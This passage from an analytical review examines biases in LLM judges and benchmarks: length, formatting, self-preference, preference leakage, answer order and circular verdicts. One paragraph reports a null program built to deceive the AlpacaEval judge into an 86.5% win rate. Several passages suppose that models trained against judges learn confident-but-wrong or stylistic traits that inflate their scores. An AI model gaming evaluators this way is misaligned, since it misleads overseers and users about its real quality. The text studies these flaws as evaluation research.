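*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the response. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity, and by definition is independent of length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy. This is higher when a response contains more varied content and doesn't increase when text repeats. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

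To test the effect of desirability, researchers kept information mass roughly constant and had GPT-4 write responses that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details. All of these had win rates far below 50% against GPT-4's normal answers. Pasting the same answer three times also brought the win rate below 50%, even though it tripled the length. GPT-4 as a judge therefore doesn't favor answers simply because they are longer. When the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for a change in desirability, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often.

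These experiments suggest that both parts matter, but they don't show that their effects are additive. Entropy also doesn't measure whether a detail is true or invented. An error should lower desirability, but only if the judge notices it. A judge who misses it will count the false detail as extra information. Wu and Aji's crowd workers often preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one.

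Hu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4's answers with the AlpacaEval reference answers, and set the results beside the two automatic scores.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate differs from the human win rate by about 4 points on average, and the length-controlled rate differs by about 16. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This is a bit harsh, because the corrected score estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, while people judged answers of unequal length. But Dubois and colleagues justify their correction partly by its agreement with human preferences, so the mismatch counts against the correction.

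The two studies are easier to reconcile because they compare different things. Dubois and colleagues rank different models, and some of the best ones write short answers, so removing the effect of length improves the ranking. Hu and colleagues compare several versions of one model's answers, and the short version often contains less information. The successive rounds of the self-rewarding model resemble this second case, since they all come from the same base model. Controlling for length could therefore understate the progress from one round to the next, even if it correctly ranks the model behind Claude 2.

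Hu and colleagues instead compared answers of similar length from the start. They had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and matched each tested answer with a reference in the same range. With this method, called AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rates were within about a point of those from human judges. The matching is fairly loose, though, since a 60-word answer can still be compared with one of 190 words.

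They used it to measure how much of the benefit of preference training comes from longer answers. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open assistants, before and after DPO, a form of preference training. At 70 billion parameters, DPO made the answers 45% longer and raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with references of similar length. At 7 billion, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Matching the lengths therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement for the larger model and a third for the smaller one. The share could well be larger for the self-rewarding model, whose answers grew by 134%.

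### Asking for a particular length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Length control uses the length of the reference model's answer as the standard, but not every user wants GPT-4 Turbo's usual 2,000 characters.

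The length-controlled win rate still depends on how long the answers are. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, and its score ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limits. A developer could still gain several points by finding the best length, although far fewer than GPT-4 Turbo gained in raw win rate when it was asked for detail.

"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" proposes putting a word limit in the prompt. For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is the reference that responses are compared with. A response over the limit loses automatically. This changes the ranking a lot. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a win rate of 38.5%, ahead of GPT-4o at 35.7%, whereas GPT-4o leads by 57.5% to 34.4% on the length-controlled leaderboard.

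However, the new test partly measures how often a model obeys the length limit. GPT-4o exceeded the limit on 39% of prompts and Llama on 10%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% of the time and Llama about 43%. Llama came out ahead because it obeyed the limit more often, and how much that should count depends on how often users set one.

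## Other errors of judge models

Factors other than length can also sway a judge model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), which introduced the method to many researchers, found that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for the judge's own answers. Such errors matter most here when they affect a self-bootstrapped assistant and its rival differently.

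### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may overrate its own answers because it prefers their style and layout. This bias is hard to measure, since a strong model may pick its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts "gold judgments", a proxy for the answers' true quality, from the scores that a judge gives its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this correction is not enough. A model that failed a question is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. On prompts where the judge's own answer was the worse one, they measured the probability the judge gave that answer. Then they replaced it with a losing answer from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference. When they repeated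 four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

The remaining self-preference on AlpacaEval varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own losing answers a probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 percentage points of that were self-preference. For Qwen 2.5, self-preference was about zero in the smallest versions and 11.9 points at 32 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, the model that SAO started from, it was 22.9 points. Other language models decided which answers had lost, so some of this measured self-preference may come from different standards for a good answer.

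Some newer models favour their own answers when judging, while others are biased against them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts, using only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine did the opposite. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer on 74% of pairs, whichever answer was shown first. In comparable pairs written by other models, it chose a designated answer 43% of the time. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 23 percentage points less often than this baseline. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

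Self-preference is a particular concern in AlpacaEval 2.0, because GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with its own. Dubois and colleagues also tested other judges. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
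| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral Large put itself ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but it also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 9.6 points more, so most of the difference is probably not self-preference. Claude gave three of the four models lower win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, which would be surprising if GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred its own answers.

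If GPT-4 Turbo has such a bias, it lowers the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of self-bootstrapped models and of nearly all other models. The bias cannot explain why SAO's Gemma scored higher than GPT-4o, since GPT-4o is closely related to the judge and should have benefited more.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge may also favour models trained on its answers, as AlpacaEval's documentation warns. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the tuned copies against each other.

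Their leakage score compares the win rate *W* that a teacher gives its own student with *M*, the average of the win rates that both teachers give that student:

leakage = (*W* − *M*) / *M*

The published score averages this over the two students. It was 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two Mistral 7B students, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini. If the two students were equally good, each would have had a win rate of about 59% when judged by its own teacher and 41% when judged by the other. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was only 1.4%. All the high scores involved Gemini, so the effect may depend on how much two teachers differ in style.

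The table shows how the scores of the GPT-4o and Gemini students changed with the connection between the judge and the training data. Arena-Hard is a test of 500 difficult questions that also uses a judge model.

| Connection | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 18.4% | 28.7% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for new prompts | 26.3% | 18.3% |
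| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| A model from another series by the same company wrote them | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| The judge only chose between pairs of answers | 2.7% | 7.7% |

When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. But the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Much of the bias therefore comes from a writing style that the student learned from its teacher.

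This error should make Humpback look worse than it is compared with distilled models. People wrote most of the training responses for Humpback and LIMA, so neither model had this advantage, and leakage cannot explain the gap between them. Among evenly matched models, one distilled from the judge might gain about 9 points, which is half the difference between the two teachers' verdicts. Vicuna and Alpaca learned from OpenAI models older than GPT-4, so the fourth row is probably the best guide for them. It implies an advantage of only about one point.

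Li, Sun and colleagues also looked for the effect on real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Chatbot Arena. This is weak evidence, because all three models belong to one family and the two leaderboards differ in many other ways.

The judge in G-Zero's evaluation, Qwen3-235B, also came from the same family as the model it judged, which was built from Qwen3-8B. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3-235B chose its own answers 9 points more often than the baseline. But a preference for models from its own family would have raised the smaller model's score both before and after training, so it should have little effect on the change that Huang and colleagues report.

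### When a judge selects the training data

Humpback's own model graded its candidate training pairs, and the self-rewarding model graded its own answers. GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo then judged the finished assistants. If the training and test judges both favour a trait unrelated to helpfulness, training will push the assistant towards that trait and the test will give it a higher score. Unlike leakage from a teacher's answers, this error would inflate a self-bootstrapped model's scores.

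The last row of the table is the most direct evidence of the effect's size. Li, Sun and colleagues first tuned Mistral 7B on human-written examples, some of them from LIMA and Open Assistant. For each new prompt they sampled two answers, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one, and trained the model on these choices with DPO. The same two judges then evaluated the trained models. The leakage was 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.4% when the judge had written the answers.

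For evenly matched students, 2.7% means the two judges' win rates differed by 2.7 points. If the judges disagreed on 30% of the 805 prompts, the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the difference could be chance. The 7.7% on Arena-Hard is larger than its margin of about 4.8 points. A small effect therefore seems likely, even though the experiment used the same judge at both stages. For Humpback and the self-rewarding model, a version of LLaMA selected the training data and a GPT-4 model tested the results, so the two models' preferences presumably overlapped less.

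But stronger selection could make the effect larger. Li and colleagues kept only about 8% of Humpback's 502,000 candidate pairs. If grades follow a bell curve, the better of two answers averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the top 8% average 1.84, so any irrelevant feature that raised a pair's grade was selected about three times as strongly as in the two-answer experiment. The self-rewarding model's selection was milder but repeated over several rounds, so its effect could also accumulate. Having several unrelated judges rescore the finished models would show how much this matters.

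Self-preference in the narrow sense has almost no effect on this kind of training. The self-rewarding model ranks only candidate answers it wrote itself, as does SAO's Gemma, so a bias towards its own work doesn't favour one answer over another.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The metric can therefore give a high score to a useless system, and a score from an unknown developer means little until someone has read the answers. The result doesn't show that honest entries have inflated scores, because the response was designed to deceive the judge and anyone reading a few answers would notice.

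### The order of the answers

Some judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. To see how far AlpacaEval's random order corrects this, suppose a judge picks the first answer on a share *b* of prompts, whatever the answers contain, and decides on content otherwise. If the tested model would win a share *p* of prompts on content, its expected win rate is

*W* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*/2

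because it comes first half the time and so wins half of the affected prompts. Random order removes the advantage of a position, but it leaves a pull towards 50%. With *b* = 10%, Humpback's 83.7% would correspond to 87.4% on content and LIMA's 62.7% to 64.1%. Humpback's lead would then be 23 points instead of 21, so order effects probably made it look slightly smaller. Judging every pair in both orders gives the same expected win rate with less noise, and it also reveals which verdicts depended on the order.

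*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this for 21 judges by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. That distance is *b*/2 in the formula above. It ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o was 4.5 points away, so order would have decided about 9% of its verdicts. Newer models were not always better, as Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points away but GPT-5.4 was 8.3.

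Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had large order effects even though they gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible order effects in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two results probably differ because Soumik showed the judges pairs of identical answers and allowed them to call a tie. Judges can easily avoid favouring a position in that test, but it is harder with real answers that differ slightly.

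Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair, close to the 14.6% that AlpacaEval reported for GPT-4. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. The judges' verdicts never changed on about three in ten questions, while on another 28% of questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

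These conditions are demanding because Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers and let the judges' outputs vary randomly, whereas AlpacaEval runs GPT-4 at temperature 0. Yagubyan calculates that it takes 11 verdicts on average to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. Such randomness matters a great deal for a single prompt, but much less for a win rate over 805 prompts, where random changes mostly cancel out and the standard error already includes them.

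Changes in the judge's instructions may not cancel out in the same way. If one wording consistently makes the judge pay more attention to style, for example, it will shift the whole win rate. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. That figure is rough, because with ten questions and two judges it presumably means 5 cases out of 20.

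### Verdicts that go in a circle

A win rate against one fixed reference model seems to rest on the assumption that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts. In four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts. Circular preferences were most common when all three models were about equally good.

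GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 21% to 23% of prompts. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular, so GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance. The order of the answers affected more than 96% of its sets of three comparisons. Order effects explain only some of GPT-4 Turbo's circular preferences, since others occurred on prompts where all its preferences were the same in both orders.

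A judge's preferences on a single prompt can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These circles largely disappeared when results were combined across prompts. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no circle of three in the overall results of 20 models. They did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the models' strength fit on a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

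The choice of reference model still affected the rankings considerably. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. When two lists were compared, an average of 61% of models had the same rank in both.

Some of that movement would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose model X's answers deserve 9 points on half the prompts and 3 on the rest, while model Y's always deserve 6. If the reference model's answers always deserve 5, X wins on 50% of prompts and Y wins on all of them. If they always deserve 7, X still wins on 50%, but Y wins on none. The ranking reverses without any mistake by the judge, because a win rate only counts how often a model beats the reference model.

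This does not obviously help or harm self-bootstrapped models, but it makes small differences in rank unreliable. It is also another possible reason why crowd workers preferred Humpback to Claude even though Humpback had a lower win rate against text-davinci-003. The order of Llama 2 Chat, Humpback and Guanaco seems more reliable, since it stayed the same when AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced both the judge and the reference model.

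Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and estimating their strengths with a Bradley–Terry model. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The improvement is modest and requires many more comparisons. They also propose a tournament that matches models of similar strength and needs far fewer comparisons.

### What recent audits found

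Most newer judge models still agree with people more than 80% of the time, but this figure overstates how good they are. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on 84.9% of comparisons from MT-Bench, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. For all 21 judges, the raw percentage was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa.

Correcting for chance probably explains less than half of that difference. In the earlier example with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.70. The raw percentage excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie, but the lower kappa suggests that its calculation includes them. Judges therefore seem to have particular trouble recognizing when two answers are equally good. Human raters also often disagree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports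 a kappa of 0.56 for them on another collection of verdicts, slightly below the best judge's 0.62.

Newer judges have improved most at recognizing correct answers. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts, GPT-4o was right 66.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.6% of the time. GPT-4o came out after the GPT-4 Turbo model that judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so older judges like that one were probably also poor at recognizing correct answers. A self-bootstrapped model that had learned to write confident but wrong answers would have had a better chance of getting high scores from them than from newer judges.

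The evidence is mixed on whether judges still prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length. But when Soumik had answers expanded to nearly three times their length without improving them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly preferred the longer versions, though both had shown almost no length bias in Norman and colleagues' audit. GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions.

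Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, so the judges' preference was probably not only about readability. This bias could also favour distilled models over Humpback, because imitating ChatGPT teaches a model to use lists. The strength of this bias in the original GPT-4 judge is unknown.

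Asking a judge to rate separate qualities may not solve the problem. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges rate answers to Arena-Hard's questions for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the ratings also correlated above 0.93 with each other. Good models may be good in several ways at once, but conciseness and completeness should often conflict. The ratings probably reflect one general impression, as crowd workers' accuracy ratings seemed to in Wu and Aji's study. The instruction for GPT-4 to consider accuracy when it compared Dromedary with ChatGPT is therefore little assurance that it checked the facts.

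Feuer and colleagues also show that converting the verdicts to Elo ratings hides this uncertainty. The conversion fits a smooth ranking almost perfectly, even when the judge's reasons for its verdicts are mostly unexplained.

Better procedures help some judge models agree with humans more often. Soumik had judges reason step by step, score five criteria and compare the answers in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts differed. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for each when ties counted. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could be due to chance.

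This progress does not change the published scores of the earlier self-bootstrapped models. Klu reports that AlpacaEval's developers last updated the official leaderboard in December 2024. They added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its verdicts are not comparable with the published ones.

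## Tests with known correct answers

Some tests use a program instead of a judge to compare each response with a stored answer, so a confident tone or a neat list earns no marks. However, the program can mark a correct answer wrong because it is in a form the program wasn't written to accept. This weakness matters a lot for models that have only just learned to follow instructions.

### Self-Instruct on 119 research tasks

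Self-Instruct scored 39.9, against InstructGPT's 40.8, on a benchmark that many of the Self-Instruct researchers had built earlier. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition and a set of items with acceptable answers. They reserved 119 English tasks for testing, including question rewriting and grammar correction. For the Self-Instruct paper, Wang and colleagues gave each model the definition of every test task and 100 items from it, and scored the responses with ROUGE-L.

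| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| T5-LM, a much smaller untuned model | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT 001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The 33-point gain over untuned GPT-3 that Wang and colleagues highlight overstates how much GPT-3 learned, because the untuned model rambled. The researchers set no stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the software end a response, so a response could run to 1,024 tokens. They had used several stop sequences when GPT-3 was writing the training data.

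Extra text lowers ROUGE-L even when the answer is right. The score depends on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. If this series has *L* words, the reference answer has *m* and the response has *n*, then

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose the reference answer is "the universe and human stupidity". A model that writes only those five words scores 100 × 10/10 = 100. One response in Wang and colleagues' human-rating spreadsheet starts with the same five words and then keeps repeating the line "Input: I have never let my schooling interfere with my education." Each repetition adds 11 words, so the score falls to 100 × 10/32 = 31 after two repetitions and 100 × 10/230 = 4 after twenty. The human rater penalized the repetition less, giving this response a C and responses that stopped after the five words a B.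 Extra words lower the score most when the reference answer is a single word. For example, "yes" followed by 99 other words scores 2.

Untuned GPT-3's score of 6.8 almost certainly understates its ability. Wang, Mishra and colleagues balanced the labels in their classification tasks, so a program that picked a label at random and then stopped would score about 50 on a two-label task. T5-LM, also untuned, scored nearly four times as high as GPT-3 with a sixteenth as many parameters. A simple way to get a fairer baseline would have been to cut off GPT-3's responses at the first blank line, or to include two worked examples in the prompt, as the benchmark's default set-up does.

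GPT-3 tuned on T0 data, a public collection of language tasks, is a better comparison. That tuning raised the score by 31.1 points, only 2.0 fewer than tuning on Self-Instruct's own data. The score also stopped improving after a few hundred generated instructions, whereas human ratings on everyday requests kept rising until about 16,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because their generated tasks differ from typical research tasks. The model may also have quickly learned to give a short answer and stop, and then had little else to gain on this benchmark.

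Wang and colleagues report no margins of error. A model that does well on one item in a task tends to do well on the others, so the effective sample size is closer to the 119 tasks than to the 11,900 items. If the gap between two models typically varies by 10 points from task to task, the average gap has a standard error of 10/√119, or 0.9 points, and a margin of error of 1.8 points. In that case, the 0.9 points by which Self-Instruct trails InstructGPT could easily be due to chance, and its lead over the model trained on T0 data would barely exceed the margin.

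GPT-3 scored highest on Super-NaturalInstructions when the researchers trained it on the benchmark's own style of task. Tuning it on the benchmark's training set gave a score of 49.5, well above InstructGPT's. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the similar instructions and formatting in the training and test sets. Adding the same training set to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score by 11.7 points but lowered the share of acceptable responses to the 252 everyday instructions from 63.9% to 54.4%.

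The researchers left InstructGPT 002 and 003 out of this test because OpenAI had trained them on recent user data that probably included the test set. Any benchmark with public answers carries this risk, which grows as the benchmark ages.

### Humpback on knowledge and common sense

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of rambling when they tested Humpback on common sense by checking which of the given options the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. They also used MMLU, the multiple-choice test of many subjects on which Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models had failed to improve. None of the prompts contained worked examples.

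| Test | LLaMA 33B | Humpback 33B | LLaMA 65B | Humpback 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.2 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 60.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.2 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.0 | 84.4 | 78.9 | 88.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 54.8 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 58.6 | 46.4 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 49.5 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 59.0 |

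Most scores rose, and Li and colleagues describe those gains without discussing the losses. PIQA scores fell at both model sizes. OpenBookQA scores fell by 12.2 points at 33 billion parameters but rose by 3.8 at 65 billion. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 6 points. Chance could therefore explain the rise but not the fall. Tuning more likely changed how the models responded to the way the test asks its questions than removed their knowledge of elementary science. It would be odd for the same method to remove that knowledge from one model and leave it intact in a larger one.

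On MMLU, Humpback 65B scored 4.2 points higher than LLaMA, but LLaMA outscored Humpback when its prompt included five example questions with their answers.

| Model and prompt | Humanities | Science and mathematics | Social sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, no examples | 63.0 | 42.5 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 54.8 |
| LLaMA 65B, five examples | 61.8 | 51.7 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 63.4 |
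| Humpback 65B, no examples | 65.6 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 60.8 | 59.0 |

The five examples are different questions from the one being asked, so they show LLaMA what kind of answer to give but rarely contain the fact it needs. LLaMA must therefore already have known enough to score 63.4. Humpback's training recovered about half of the improvement that the examples gave. This is good evidence that tuning made the model's knowledge easier to reach, but no evidence that it added any. The humanities are a possible exception, because Humpback beat the better of LLaMA's two scores there by 2.6 points, perhaps because of facts in its web training data. Li and colleagues could have checked by giving Humpback the five examples too, since a score clearly above 63.4 would have suggested new knowledge.

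A model that is easier to query is still more useful, since few people type five worked examples before asking a question. But other kinds of instruction tuning may bring the same benefit, and Li and colleagues give no scores for LIMA on these tests. The results therefore can't show whether Humpback, which has a much higher win rate than LIMA, also does better on knowledge or reasoning.

### Accuracy and win rate on the same questions

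*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) measured accuracy and win rate on the same questions. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SubQA, which requires combining several facts. For each test, the researchers tuned one copy of the base model Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the tested task. GPT-4o chose the better response, using the prompt from the LIMA paper.

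| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA model preferred | Task model preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On the mathematics problems, the model trained on task data was right three times as often as the LIMA model (46.5% against 14.7%), but GPT-4o almost never preferred its answers. GPT-4o must often have chosen a wrong answer over a correct one. The task model alone was correct on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems, and the LIMA model failed to win on only 15.6%. GPT-4o therefore chose the LIMA model's wrong answer over a correct one on at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2% of the problems, which is at least half of those that only the task model solved.

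Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the LIMA model's chatbot style. The task model had learned to write short sub-questions and answers, followed by a marker and the result, which a reader might find unattractive. A judge asked to pick the more helpful response can reasonably give some weight to presentation, but hardly enough to excuse a wrong result in arithmetic. Win rates do not always mislead, since they agreed with accuracy on SubQA.

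The experiment shows that a model can have a very high win rate and much lower accuracy, so a win rate from conversation shouldn't be read as evidence of reasoning ability. The accuracy figures don't show that LIMA's data are bad, because the other model had been trained on exactly the kind of problems in the test, much as the models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions had been.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting mistakes largely disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining as they added more examples. They conclude that Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis that tuning mainly teaches format is at best an oversimplification. Their results don't show whether the extra examples taught the models new reasoning or made them more reliable at using the reasoning they already had.

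Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. They trained an adjustment to this layer of Llama 2 so that its word choices resembled those of Llama 2 Chat, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The adjusted model could restyle its text but had no new way of processing the question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

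| Version of Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Tuned on LIMA data | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with adjusted last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The adjustment alone gave the base model 53% of the improvement seen in Llama 2 Chat at the smaller size and 62% at the larger one. In one problem, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The adjusted model correctly calculated the cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Llama 2 Chat got the total right.

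Style can therefore raise a score on a test with known answers too, because a model that sets out its steps is more likely to reach the correct result. This is more useful than impressing a judge with a confident tone. A self-bootstrapped assistant could also improve on mathematics problems by learning to lay out its work, without learning any new mathematics.

### Judge scores and benchmarks across many models

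The mathematics experiment used one pair of models, chosen to differ a lot. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked for the same mismatch more broadly. They combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions with known answers and separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. About 85% of the questions concern safety, and only 740 concern instruction following.

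Feuer and colleagues first compared how existing tests score eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94). Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. They state in their abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Eight models are too few to support that claim, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

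Better evidence comes from models that share a base, Llama 3 8B. Feuer and colleagues tuned each model on one of three instruction datasets, then trained it further on a public preference dataset with DPO, the method Yuan and colleagues used for their self-rewarding model. The table shows the scores before and after DPO.

| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
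|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose each time, more than doubling in two cases, while knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Each knowledge score has a margin of error of only 0.5 points, so these losses are probably real. The instruction-following scores have margins of about 3.5 points, too wide to show whether anything changed. The models did not generate the preference data themselves, so the result is relevant to self-rewarding models only because both use the same training method. The result still resembles SAO's effect on Gemma, which was also much larger on win rate than on benchmarks.

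Feuer and colleagues also altered the responses of the model with the highest judge score. When they changed one important fact in every response, the model's Arena-Hard score dropped by 13%. Compressing the responses lowered the score by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A long response with one wrong fact can still be mostly useful, but it is hard to justify penalizing the error so much less than sarcasm. The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money, and the best newer judges might notice more of the errors.

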